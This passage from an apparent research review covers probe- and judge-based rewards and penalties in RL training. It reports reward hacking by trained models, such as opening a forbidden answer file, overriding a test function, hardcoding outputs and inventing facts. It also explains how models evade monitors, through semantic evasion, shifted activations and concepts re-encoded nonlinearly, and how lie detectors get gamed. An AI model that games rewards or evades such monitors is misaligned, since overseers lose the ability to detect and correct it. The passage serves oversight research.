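In the probe's training data, a methodical style and correct arithmetic tended to go together. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted markers of this style, such as "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. In the ordinary model, 15% of answers contained at least three of the seven kinds of marker. After the second run, every answer did, and the markers were no longer related to correctness. For example, when asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, then submitted (97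 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

The probe read a reference copy of the model, so no gradient passed through it. The researchers reloaded the copy from the latest version of the model in each round, so the activations could still drift. But the change in style is what one would expect from semantic evasion, which a permanently frozen copy wouldn't have prevented.

A probe can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still be a bad reward, because the AUROC hardly depends on rare answers and reinforcement learning can make rare answers common. Suppose correct answers score 0.95, and one answer in 10,000 is wrong but scores 0.99. In the ideal case described by the exponential tilt, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to a correct one by

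exp((0.99 − 0.95) / β)

With β = 0.05, this is about 2.2, and the wrong answer stays rare. With β = 0.001, the KL coefficient in the Stanford runs, it is more than 10¹⁷, so nearly every answer would end up the wrong kind. A 100-step run moves in that direction but doesn't get that far.

Choosing among a few answers is much less likely to select one that the probe wrongly scores highly. In the same example, a set of 16 answers has a 0.16% chance of containing the misleading one. In the actual study, generating 16 answers and taking the one with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

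No experiment isolates why RLFR held up and this reward didn't. One likely reason is the probes' training data. Most of the corrections Prasad and colleagues used were failures that looked successful, so a probe couldn't identify the successful ones by style alone, but Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe had few examples of wrong answers in a methodical style. RLFR also scored legibility and relevance separately and used a much larger model.

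For tasks with a checker, Yeung and Ramaswamy stopped accuracy from collapsing by multiplying the probe's score by the checker's. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, so a wrong answer's reward is at most 0.1, whatever the probe's score. Accuracy wasn't reliably higher than with the checker alone, so the result doesn't show that the probe adds anything. Another way to keep the checker is to subtract a probe-based penalty from the task reward.

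### Rewarding reasoning that matches the activations

An internal reading can also serve as one side of a comparison. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, rewarded models when the method they described in their written reasoning matched the method a probe detected. They studied three models with 8–9 billion parameters on three tasks:

- In two-step questions, such as who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, the probe looks for the intermediate answer, Justin Bieber.
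- In multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, it detects whether the hint influenced the model.
- In two-digit multiplication, it detects whether the model adds up the partial products it has written or recalls the answer directly.

The researchers measured agreement by averaging two F1 scores, one for cases in which the probe detects the method and one for cases in which it doesn't. Each score is twice the number of agreements of that kind, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements. For Gemma 2 on two-step questions, both the reasoning and the probe indicated the intermediate answer in 16.4% of cases, neither did in 29.3%, and only the reasoning did in 54.3%. The two scores are 32.8 / 87.1 = 0.38 and 58.6 / 112.9 = 0.52, which average 0.45. Across all models and tasks, agreement before training ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

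The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for agreement. The researchers used it for DPO and GRPO, and also fine-tuned each model on its own answers that showed agreement. The best method for each model and task raised agreement by 25.5% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on the first two tasks and rose on multiplication. GRPO, which keeps training against the probe as the model changes, gave the smallest gains and once reduced agreement. Measures that didn't use the training probes also improved, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned to satisfy those probes.

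The improvement had different causes, and in multiplication it came from a change in how the models calculated. Hong and colleagues replaced partial products in the written working with wrong numbers and checked whether the final output changed. Among the examples where agreement had improved, the output changed 29% of the time before training and 72% after. The effect across all examples was smaller.

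On the other two tasks, the models mainly changed what they reported. Before training, Llama's and Gemma's written reasoning acknowledged only 23–29% of the hints that influenced their answers. A developer trying to monitor reasoning would want that share to rise. But in Qwen3, the only model with a breakdown of the change, the largest improvement came from no longer crediting hints that hadn't affected the answer, rather than from acknowledging more of the hints that had.

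### Rewarding patterns of attention

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, tried to reward good reasoning without naming a concept. Their scorer, a 46-million-parameter network, takes the model's final-layer activations and attention maps as input. Attention maps record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The scorer learned to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem, and real attention maps above scrambled ones.

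The scorer picked the correct solution in 79% of pairs for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and in 85% for one with 4 billion. Shuffling the attention maps lowered these figures to 63% and 76%, so the scorer uses attention. It also favoured solutions that a judge model rated as better reasoned, even among correct solutions.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers add the internal score to the ordinary signal from checking answers:

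advantage = ordinary advantage + β × (score − average score of the group)

Here β is the weight of the internal score, not of the KL penalty. The advantage determines how much more or less likely the update makes an answer. The researchers periodically retrain the scorer on new solutions because the model's attention patterns change as it learns.

Han and colleagues tested an internal score with several reinforcement learning methods on four mathematics benchmarks. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 2.88 percentage points on average. Average accuracy per attempt rose by only about 0.8 points, and on some benchmarks it fell. They suggest that the score mainly makes the set of solutions better and more varied.

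Some of these gains come from very few problems. With GRPO and the smaller model, the share of problems solved at least once rose by 3.35 points, but half of that gain came from solving two more problems on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The weight of the internal score, β, also needs tuning. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved on all three benchmarks in that test, probably because the internal score began to outweigh the correctness of the answer.

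## Penalising reward hacking with a probe

A developer can keep a task's existing reward and subtract a penalty when a probe detects cheating. The task reward still defines success, so the probe only has to recognise cheating. But the penalty must outweigh what the model gains by cheating, and training may still favour cheating that the probe misses. Three groups tested such penalties in 2026 on tasks where cheating increased the reward, and their results range from near-complete success to failure in most runs.

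### A forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. The exact number is in a separate file, which the prompt forbids the model to open. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 on the first try, 0.9 on the second and slightly less on each later try, whether or not the model opened the file. Failure gets 0.

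The model could also earn the full reward without peeking, because the target was always the lowest number in the interval. The prompt didn't mention this, but the model could learn it during training.

To compute the penalty, the researchers took the probe's highest reading in each rollout, subtracted the average for the group of 32 rollouts and divided by the group's standard deviation. They subtracted 0.4 times the result from that rollout's reward, or a smaller multiple if rewards in the group varied less than at the start of training.

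This scaling makes the penalty larger when peeking is rare. Suppose 5 of the 32 rollouts peek, about the rate before training, and the probe gives those 5 the same score and the other 27 a single lower one. At full strength, the penalty subtracts 0.93 from the reward of each rollout that peeks and adds 0.17 to each of the others. A successful peek then gets a reward of 0.07, less than the 0.17 for an honest failure. If half of the rollouts peeked, a successful peek would get 0.6, more than the 0.4 for an honest failure. A developer should therefore apply the penalty from the start, before peeking becomes common.

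Without the penalty, peeking rose from about 15% of rollouts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With the penalty, peeking almost stopped within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. These figures are averages over three runs. A penalty along a random direction had no effect. Detached scores, attached scores and scores from a frozen copy of a larger model all worked, although attached scores damaged the original probe.

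Removing the peeking rollouts from training, without penalising them, prevented cheating in only one of three runs.

The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the solution. Before any training, the model peeked in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with a penalty peeked in at most 0.4%. They solved 48–60% honestly when the score came from their own activations and 71% when it came from the frozen copy. None of them had trained on chess, but the cheat was the same in both tasks, so the result doesn't show that the penalty would prevent other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with tests.

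### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda had much less success in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with ten runs for each setting.

In the coding task, the model gets a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will check the program. If the model writes its own function with that name, it replaces the real one, and any program can pass.

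In the medical task, a patient's question comes with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. In the third task, it writes short biographies and is rewarded for accuracy, quality and the number of facts. Because the number of facts counts double, the model learns to invent facts. Without a monitor, the share of its factual claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

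The researchers first tried a simple penalty on the coding task. Whenever a monitor flagged an answer, they subtracted 3 from its reward, as much as a correct program earned. One monitor was a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy, and the other was a language model, Qwen3 235B, acting as judge. In most runs with either monitor, the model being trained still ended up hacking. It was only slightly better at programming after training with the judge than before, and slightly worse after training with the probe.

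### How the monitors failed

To distinguish semantic evasion from representation evasion, Wong and colleagues fed the same answer to the original and trained models and ran the same probe on both sets of activations. Suppose the probe flags scores above 0.48. If a hack scores 0.4 in both models, the probe would have missed it before training too, so this is semantic evasion. If it scores 0.7 in the original model and 0.4 in the trained one, the activations have changed, so this is representation evasion.

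In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed once hacking was common. The probe's score was detached, so no gradient flowed through it, and the penalty on the reward was enough to produce both kinds of evasion. The probe's scores fell by 0.24 on average, and this change was mostly confined to the layer the probe read and a nearby earlier one.

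The judge failed on text that made hacks look more legitimate. Under the judge's penalty, the share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%. The share with comments admitting that the code was broken or inefficient, which had made hacks easier to catch, fell from 42% to 6%. Each of these traits correlated at most weakly with the judge's errors, so no single trait explains the failure.

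Adding a second judge may not help much. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges that weren't used in training also did 30–34% worse on the same answers.

To find out how much accuracy matters, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Simulated monitors that were 90% or 70% accurate did at least as well as the real ones, including those that had been more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for training to exploit, so a simulated monitor catches the same share of hacks throughout training.

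### When hacking stops paying

The rewards in the coding task show how strong a penalty has to be. A successful hack earns 3.5, and a 90% accurate monitor takes away 3 in 90% of cases:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When hacking took off, the model was solving about 35% of the problems honestly. An honest attempt earns 3.5 if it succeeds and usually 0.5 if it fails, and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts:

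0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earns more reward. Wong and colleagues give the same two totals, but they describe the false alarms as affecting only correct attempts, which would raise the second total to about 1.4.

For any monitor, hacking stops paying on average when

penalty > 3 × (1 − solve rate) / (share of hacks flagged − share of honest answers flagged)

The table applies this formula to the monitors in the study, using a solve rate of 35% and each monitor's error rates on held-out answers before that monitor was used in training.

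| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| Probe, usual cut-off | 51% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Probe, strict cut-off | 13% | 0.8% | 16 |
| Probe, lenient cut-off | 88% | 40% | 4.0 |

The actual penalty of 3 was too small for the probe at its usual cut-off. Even before any evasion, hacking earned an average reward of about 2.0, compared with 1.3 for an honest attempt. With the judge, the two rewards were almost equal, so even a small drop in the judge's accuracy would favour hacking. Evasion then made the monitors worse.

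A larger penalty can compensate for missed hacks, but it soon outweighs the reward for the task. At the strict cut-off, the probe misses 87% of hacks, so the penalty has to be more than five times the reward for a correct program. Each false alarm then subtracts more than the reward for five correct programs.

In another test, the researchers made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and set its maximum at 6. Almost every answer then lost some reward, and the average penalty came close to the reward for a correct program. In 40% of these runs, the answers became useless. One model submitted a program that only printed "Hello, world!", and others returned blank space or gibberish. When the probe penalises most of the answers in a group, a useless answer that it doesn't flag can have the highest reward, so GRPO reinforces it.

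Across the coding runs, models hacked less when the penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). Larger penalties were also associated, more weakly, with more representation evasion (a correlation of −0.24 between penalty size and the change in the probe's score).

### Easier problems

The formula uses an average, but GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 under the 90% accurate monitor, so hacking still gets a higher reward. A developer can therefore reduce the incentive to hack by choosing problems that the model can sometimes solve.

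Wong and colleagues tested this with three sets of coding problems, which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a monitor, the model ended up hacking in every run on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Training twice as long on the easiest set barely changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

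They also made monitored runs less likely to hack, as the formula predicts. For the judge, raising the solve rate from 20% to 49% lowers the required penalty from 3.8 to 2.4.

### Discarding flagged answers

A developer can also discard flagged answers, a method researchers call screening. Training then compares the remaining answers in the group only with one another, and the flagged ones affect neither the average nor the update.

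With a probe, screening prevented representation evasion completely. This makes sense because an answer whose score is already below the cut-off gains nothing from a lower one. In some runs, the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With a judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

Even with screening based on the true labels, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs. An answer was labelled a hack only if the model replaced the test function and its program was wrong. Answers that replaced the test function but had a correct program stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the function. It could then do the same on problems it couldn't solve. A penalty counters this by making successful hacks less likely, whereas screening only stops them from becoming more likely.

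Screening can also remove too many answers. *Steering RL Training*, a smaller study that the same researchers published in December 2025, describes a run in which a probe discarded more than half of them. Correct programs were rare, so the few hacks the probe missed had a large influence on each update, and hacking became the model's dominant behaviour.

### Other tasks, and probe against judge

For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues made four changes together. They lowered the cut-offs so that the monitors flagged more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probe for screening instead of penalties. The table shows how many percentage points the hacking rate changed compared with training without a monitor.

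| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| Biography | −9 | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. But the probe was a poor detector. At its new cut-off, it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of other answers, so the researchers had to discard a large share of usable training data.

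In the biography task, the probe flagged 68% of the invented biographies in a test set, but only about 30% of those the model wrote as hacking rapidly increased. The judge did far better, but the checker still confirmed only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how reliable it would remain during training. On the coding task, Qwen3 235B and a more capable model, GLM 5.1, both started at about 85% accuracy. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

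### Probes trained on the cheating itself

The probes in these tests were trained on unrelated data. *Steering RL Training* had instead trained a linear probe on hacked and honest answers to the same kind of coding problem. The model hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems when trained without a monitor, but in none of them in any of three runs when trained with a penalty based on this probe.

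The probe was only 80% accurate during training, but it prevented hacking better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, which let hacking take hold in one of three runs. The researchers suspect that the probe also flagged early signs of hacking. If so, some of its false alarms helped by discouraging steps that lead to hacks. Penalising responses flagged by a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave some protection. The judge was only about 50% accurate, but the penalty probably worked because it flagged 85–95% of hacks. However, the model being trained learned less programming with this penalty. Inoculation prompts gave inconsistent protection.

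The later study repeated the test with a more complex probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs. The probe prevented hacking from taking over when the researchers repeated those three runs, and largely suppressed it in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the probe's scores fell by 0.32 on average, so the activations had changed even though the model wasn't hacking much.

False alarms can cause such a change on their own. In one run with the lenient cut-off, the model never hacked, but at first the probe flagged about 60% of its answers. Training could raise the reward by changing the activations for these harmless answers, and by the end the probe flagged almost none. On a separate set of known hacks, the share the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have considered this run a success.

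### Strong penalties and long training

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on much more data from the task itself, about 133,000 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, each with up to three rounds of testing and revision. They labelled every attempt to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. Probes trained only on successful cheating often gave failed attempts to cheat lower scores than honest work. Their labels would also have counted as cheating the correct programs with a replaced test function that Wong and colleagues' screening let through.

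For reinforcement learning, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted a weight times the probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The model couldn't edit the tests, but it could write a program that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected outputs. This cheating didn't violate the instructions, because the prompt told the model to pass "by any means necessary" and said that such a program would count as a success.

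The table shows results on new problems for runs trained on the same data, half of which had deliberately wrong tests that no genuine solution could pass.

| Penalty weight | Passing programs that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

The strong penalty almost eliminated cheating and more than tripled the number of honest passes. Some of these honest programs passed the visible tests but were not fully correct. Across the settings with strong penalties, 16–17% of attempts passed both the visible tests and a hidden set, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

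The weakest penalty, with a weight of 0.5, failed because cheating still earned the most reward on problems with a wrong test, even though the probe recognised it. After the first 20 training steps, the probe gave cheating programs an average score of 0.88, so they earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while failed attempts earned about −0.08. At a weight of 1, cheating stopped altogether with longer training, so short runs can make a moderate penalty look less effective than it is.

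A strong penalty also magnifies the effect of false alarms. Jiang and colleagues tried another kind of probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. At a weight of 10, its penalty on honest passes averaged 1.99 late in the first 120 steps, twice their reward. By step 360, 2% of attempts passed honestly and 90% contained no program. With their own probe, the average penalty on honest passes was 0.05, and 22% of attempts still passed honestly at step 360.

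The problem came mainly from the labels. When the researchers retrained the question-based probe on more complete labels, 26% of attempts late in training passed honestly. A developer should track the number of honest solutions as well as cheating, because a model can avoid cheating by submitting nothing.

The study also compared its probe with detectors that read only the finished files. A classifier based on word counts failed when the model stopped writing the comments that had given its shortcuts away, and cheating returned to 46% of passing programs during training. But a classifier with 22 simple features, such as whether the expected outputs appear in the code, kept working. Between steps 140 and 240, 1.2% of passing programs cheated and 33% of attempts passed honestly, compared with 0.5% and 25% for the main probe. For this kind of cheating, a developer could get a similar result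 without reading activations.

### Why the results differ

The size of the penalty partly explains why the results disagree. In Countdown, a successful peek initially received a lower reward than an honest failure, and in the successful programming runs the maximum penalty was at least as large as the reward for passing. In Wong and colleagues' first test, a hack still received a higher reward on average than an honest attempt.

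The probe's training data probably matter too. *Steering RL Training* and the later coding experiments used the same model, the same loophole and a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program, but only the probes trained on actual hacks worked well. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier study had three runs of 200 steps and the later one had ten of 400. A probe doesn't always need to be trained on the same task, since one of the directions that worked in Countdown came from artificial examples of cheating on general programming tasks. This may be because opening a forbidden file is easier to detect than a subtle error in a test function.

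Countdown also had an unusually easy honest solution. Once the model learned that the target was the lowest number in the interval, it could earn nearly the full reward without cheating. The coding model had no such rule to learn, and many of its honest attempts earned only the 0.5 reward for a program that compiled. No study varied the penalty, the probe and the honest solution separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

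### Choosing a penalty

A developer who knows about a loophole should first try to close it. She can keep the answer file where the model can't access it, or run the tests where the model's code can't replace them. A penalty makes more sense for cheating she can't prevent in advance, such as flattery or invented facts. If the cheating is visible in the text, a capable judge or a simple classifier may work as well as a probe or better.

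If she does use a probe, she should train it on both failed and successful attempts to cheat, preferably from the same task. She should then measure its hit and false-alarm rates on answers from the first training steps, with separate rates for problems the model can't solve, and use them to set the penalty. If the penalty would have to be several times the task reward, she needs a better probe, a more lenient cut-off or easier problems.

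Screening is an alternative for reducing the risk of representation evasion, but the probe must also catch hacking attempts that happen to end in a correct answer. One successful run isn't enough evidence that either method works, because runs with the same settings can end in honest work or hacking.

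## Checking whether the monitor still works after training

After training, a developer has to test the model's behaviour and the probe separately, because the model can behave well even if the probe no longer works. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong et al.) describes some runs in which the probe largely suppressed hacking, but training changed the activations so much that the probe's scores for the same answers fell by 0.32 on average. A lack of alarms doesn't prove good behaviour, since the probe may have stopped detecting the concept. If the probe fails, the developer also needs to know whether a different probe could still read the concept.

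### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues propose five tests. Each one lets the developer change more of the original monitor.

| Level | What the developer does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuses the original probe | The monitor from before training still works |
| 2 | Fits a new linear probe at the same layer | The layer still holds the concept along some direction |
| 3 | Fits a nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still holds the concept, perhaps in a form that linear probes miss |
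| 4 | Reads another layer | The model still represents the concept somewhere |
| 5 | Has another model read the inputs or outputs | The concept is visible in the text |

A developer whose probe passes the first level can keep using it, though she should recheck the cut-off score. If the original probe fails but a new linear one works, the concept has probably moved to a different direction, and she can replace the probe as long as she has labelled examples. Until she ran the test, however, the old probe would have missed the behaviour without warning.

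If linear probes fail but a nonlinear probe works, the layer holds the concept in a more complicated form. If every probe at that layer fails, the concept may still be present in other layers. Even failure at the first four levels doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept, because a larger probe or more examples might still find it.

The fifth level uses the trained model's answers, not its activations. A judge can show that an answer is flattering, but not that the trained model represents flattery internally. Reading the trained model's answers with a frozen copy of the original model also belongs at this level.

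The choice of test texts also affects which kinds of evasion a developer can detect. Fel and colleagues ran the same texts through the model at different points in training. Since the texts don't change, any loss of accuracy must come from changes in the activations, so this method can detect representation evasion but not semantic evasion. To test for semantic evasion, a developer has to collect new answers from the trained model and label them without using the probe.

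### Moved, gone or nonlinear

In the experiments with bird photos, Fel and colleagues found three reasons why the original background direction could stop working as a detector.

The concept can move to another direction, as the background did when the penalty used a fixed direction. A new linear probe can find the new direction.

The concept can also disappear from the layer. This happened at the last layer when the penalty was gradient times input, which training can also lower by removing the concept from the activations. In these runs, the average activations for land and water merged, and the nonlinear probe failed along with the original. The plain gradient penalty doesn't include the reading as a factor, and the original direction's AUROC stayed near 1 in runs that used it.

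A developer who prefers gradient times input can block the gradient through the reading, so that training can't lower the penalty by directly shrinking the reading. When Fel and colleagues weakened this gradient enough, the original probe worked as well as it did without a penalty. Above a critical gradient strength, the probe failed abruptly, and this threshold was lower when the penalty was stronger.

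Finally, the concept can remain in a form that linear probes miss. Suppose flattery f and length c are each 1 or −1, and a layer stores the two numbers c and c × f. For flattering answers, the layer contains (1, 1) or (−1, −1). For candid ones, it contains (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If long and short answers are equally common within each group, both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But a nonlinear probe can learn to multiply the two numbers, which gives f.

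Fel and colleagues saw a similar result with LEACE, which deletes a concept by making the average activations the same with and without it. After they applied it at a middle layer of the image network, the original direction's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later, because the layers in between had turned the nonlinear form back into a linear one. The original direction kept an AUROC of 0.98–1.0 at the middle layer with all of the reliance penalties, so the concept was much easier to monitor there than after LEACE.

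### Why a deleted concept grows back

If a concept helps with the task, deleting it from the activations during training immediately creates pressure to restore it. Suppose a reward model learns from ratings equal to

rating = accuracy + 0.5 × flattery

where accuracy and flattery are unrelated and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One number in its layer carries accuracy and another carries flattery. The score is the first number plus half the second, so it matches the ratings perfectly. If the developer now deletes the second number, the score equals accuracy alone and the error (score minus rating) is −0.5 × flattery.

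The first number can also encode flattery. Let u be the weight that copies flattery into this number, and suppose it starts at 0. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for u is the average of error × flattery, or −0.5. A step of size 0.1 therefore raises u to 0.05, and the score depends on flattery again. After ten steps, u is about 0.33 if the other weights stay fixed. The deleted number gets no gradient, so the old encoding doesn't change while the new one grows.

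This is the re-encoding that Fel and colleagues studied by blocking a direction in a linear model. In exact form, the weights that read the concept change at the rate

−Pw × average of (error × concept)

Here w contains the weights that turn the layer into a score, and P removes the deleted direction. Neither factor depends on how much of the concept the layer still contains, so even a perfect deletion doesn't delay regrowth. If the concept doesn't help with the task, the average stays at zero and the concept doesn't grow back.

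The new encoding lies along Pw, the direction the score already uses for legitimate features, so deleting the concept a second time also removes some of those features. In a small nonlinear network, Fel and colleagues repeated the deletion at different intervals. When deletions were 20 or more steps apart, the network encoded the concept linearly again between them. Deleting it again then reduced accuracy to about 50%, although the model could have reached 65% without the concept.

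With ten or fewer steps between deletions, the concept moved into a nonlinear form instead. A linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the concept, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The model was still using the concept, because its accuracy after another deletion was about 80%, close to the best possible. When the researchers removed the nonlinear block above the deletion, accuracy fell to 50% even though the concept was still in the activations, so the network needs later layers that can decode the nonlinear form to use the concept.

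Checking with linear probes alone would therefore be a mistake after repeated deletion. This matters less for reliance penalties, which don't force the concept out of the activations. The evidence for the switch to a nonlinear form comes from one run of a toy model.

### Measurements in language models

Attached and detached scores can be compared in both the number game with the forbidden answer file and the training against harmful answers. The table gives the original probe's accuracy before and after training, and the accuracy of a new linear probe fitted to a model trained with an attached score. The number game figures are balanced accuracies, and the harmlessness figures are AUROCs.

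| Experiment | Before training | After an attached score | After a detached score or a frozen copy | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, 150 updates | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmlessness, 50 updates | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

All of these methods nearly eliminated cheating in the number game, so a developer who watched only the model's behaviour couldn't have known that the attached score had ruined her probe. The smaller drop in balanced accuracy with the other methods may be partly due to the cut-off, since balanced accuracy falls if all the scores shift, even when their order stays the same.

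In one harmlessness experiment, Fel and colleagues isolated the effect of the attached score by adding a penalty on the trained model's own activations to a loss computed on a frozen copy. The penalty lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Updating the training probe after every step didn't protect the original one.

The original probe did worse after longer training. After 400 updates with an attached score, its AUROC for Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02–0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a model trained without a harm penalty, so there was little sign that training had made the model represent harm in a nonlinear form.

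Original probes from other layers wouldn't have been a reliable backup. The penalty used layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward because the gradient also passes through earlier layers. The training loss was misleading too. Training through the probe made the activations larger, and the loss ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice the usual size, so it could be low partly because those tokens were left out.

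Measuring how far a concept's direction has turned is a poor substitute for testing the probe. Attached scores turned the difference of means for harmfulness by up to 62 degrees. In Mistral, the reward from a frozen copy turned it by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. After a 50-degree turn, the old direction still captures 64% (the cosine of 50 degrees) of the difference between the averages, which can be enough to separate the two groups.

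For the sycophancy penalty, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during DPO, while a new linear probe still scored perfectly. But the test replies came from ten fixed templates, five for giving in (such as "I stand corrected") and five for holding firm. The new probe only had to tell these phrases apart, so its score doesn't show that it would recognise sycophancy in the model's own words.

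All these monitoring tests used models with 7–9 billion parameters, and each harmlessness result comes from a single run. Fel and colleagues consider it an open question whether the results hold for the largest models and much longer training. They also expect that a concept could take forms their tests don't cover, such as being spread over several tokens or layers.

### When a lie detector leads to honesty

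A probe can influence training less directly, by helping to label data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

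The researchers fitted a linear lie detector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of the data. They then simulated a cheap reviewer who prefers lies and an expensive reviewer who recognises lies but sees only the answers the detector flags. They scored an undetected lie 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and these scores determined how often each answer won a comparison. They used the winning and losing answers to train with DPO, or to train a reward model for GRPO.

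Whether the model became honest depended mainly on three conditions:

- The share of lies the detector catches. When it caught fewer than about 70–75% of them, GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers.
- How much the model explores. DPO, which learns from fixed answers, kept lying below 25% for realistic detectors. GRPO tries several answers of its own to each prompt and can find the lies that earn the most.
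- The strength of the KL penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

These results can't be explained by the average value of a lie. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a typical lie is worth

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

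which is less than the 1 for a truthful answer whenever t is above one-third. At t = 0.7, a typical lie is worth −0.1. The models lied anyway, so they must have learned to write the particular lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave found that the detector depends partly on wording. With a very weak KL penalty, the answers all followed one evasive template that began with a note about responding with caution.

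This is semantic evasion, because the detector always read the original model's activations. The study therefore doesn't test whether the trained model's own activations changed. In one run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. Almost all of these lies scored below the cut-off, but many still scored much higher than honest answers. The developer could have caught those with a lower cut-off, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

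Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the procedure with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model drifted about equally far from its starting point. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The rate could have risen with model size instead, since larger reward models may also be better at learning which lies go undetected.

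Fitting a new linear probe to the trained model's activations restored accuracy after the attached scores, but here it left the rate of undetected lies about the same. This makes sense if the problem lies in the text rather than in changed activations.

A detector can also become useless by flagging too many honest answers. When tested on data like its training data, a detector that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors built from other datasets wrongly flagged 4–14% for Llama and at least 43% for Qwen at the same detection rate. In an 8B model, a detector built from other models' answers flagged more than half of the honest answers the model had written itself. A developer should therefore measure both missed lies and false alarms on the trained model's own answers.

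In this test, the lie always contradicts something in the prompt, so a monitor that reads the text can spot it easily and does better than the probe. The results may not carry over to lies that can be detected only from the activations.

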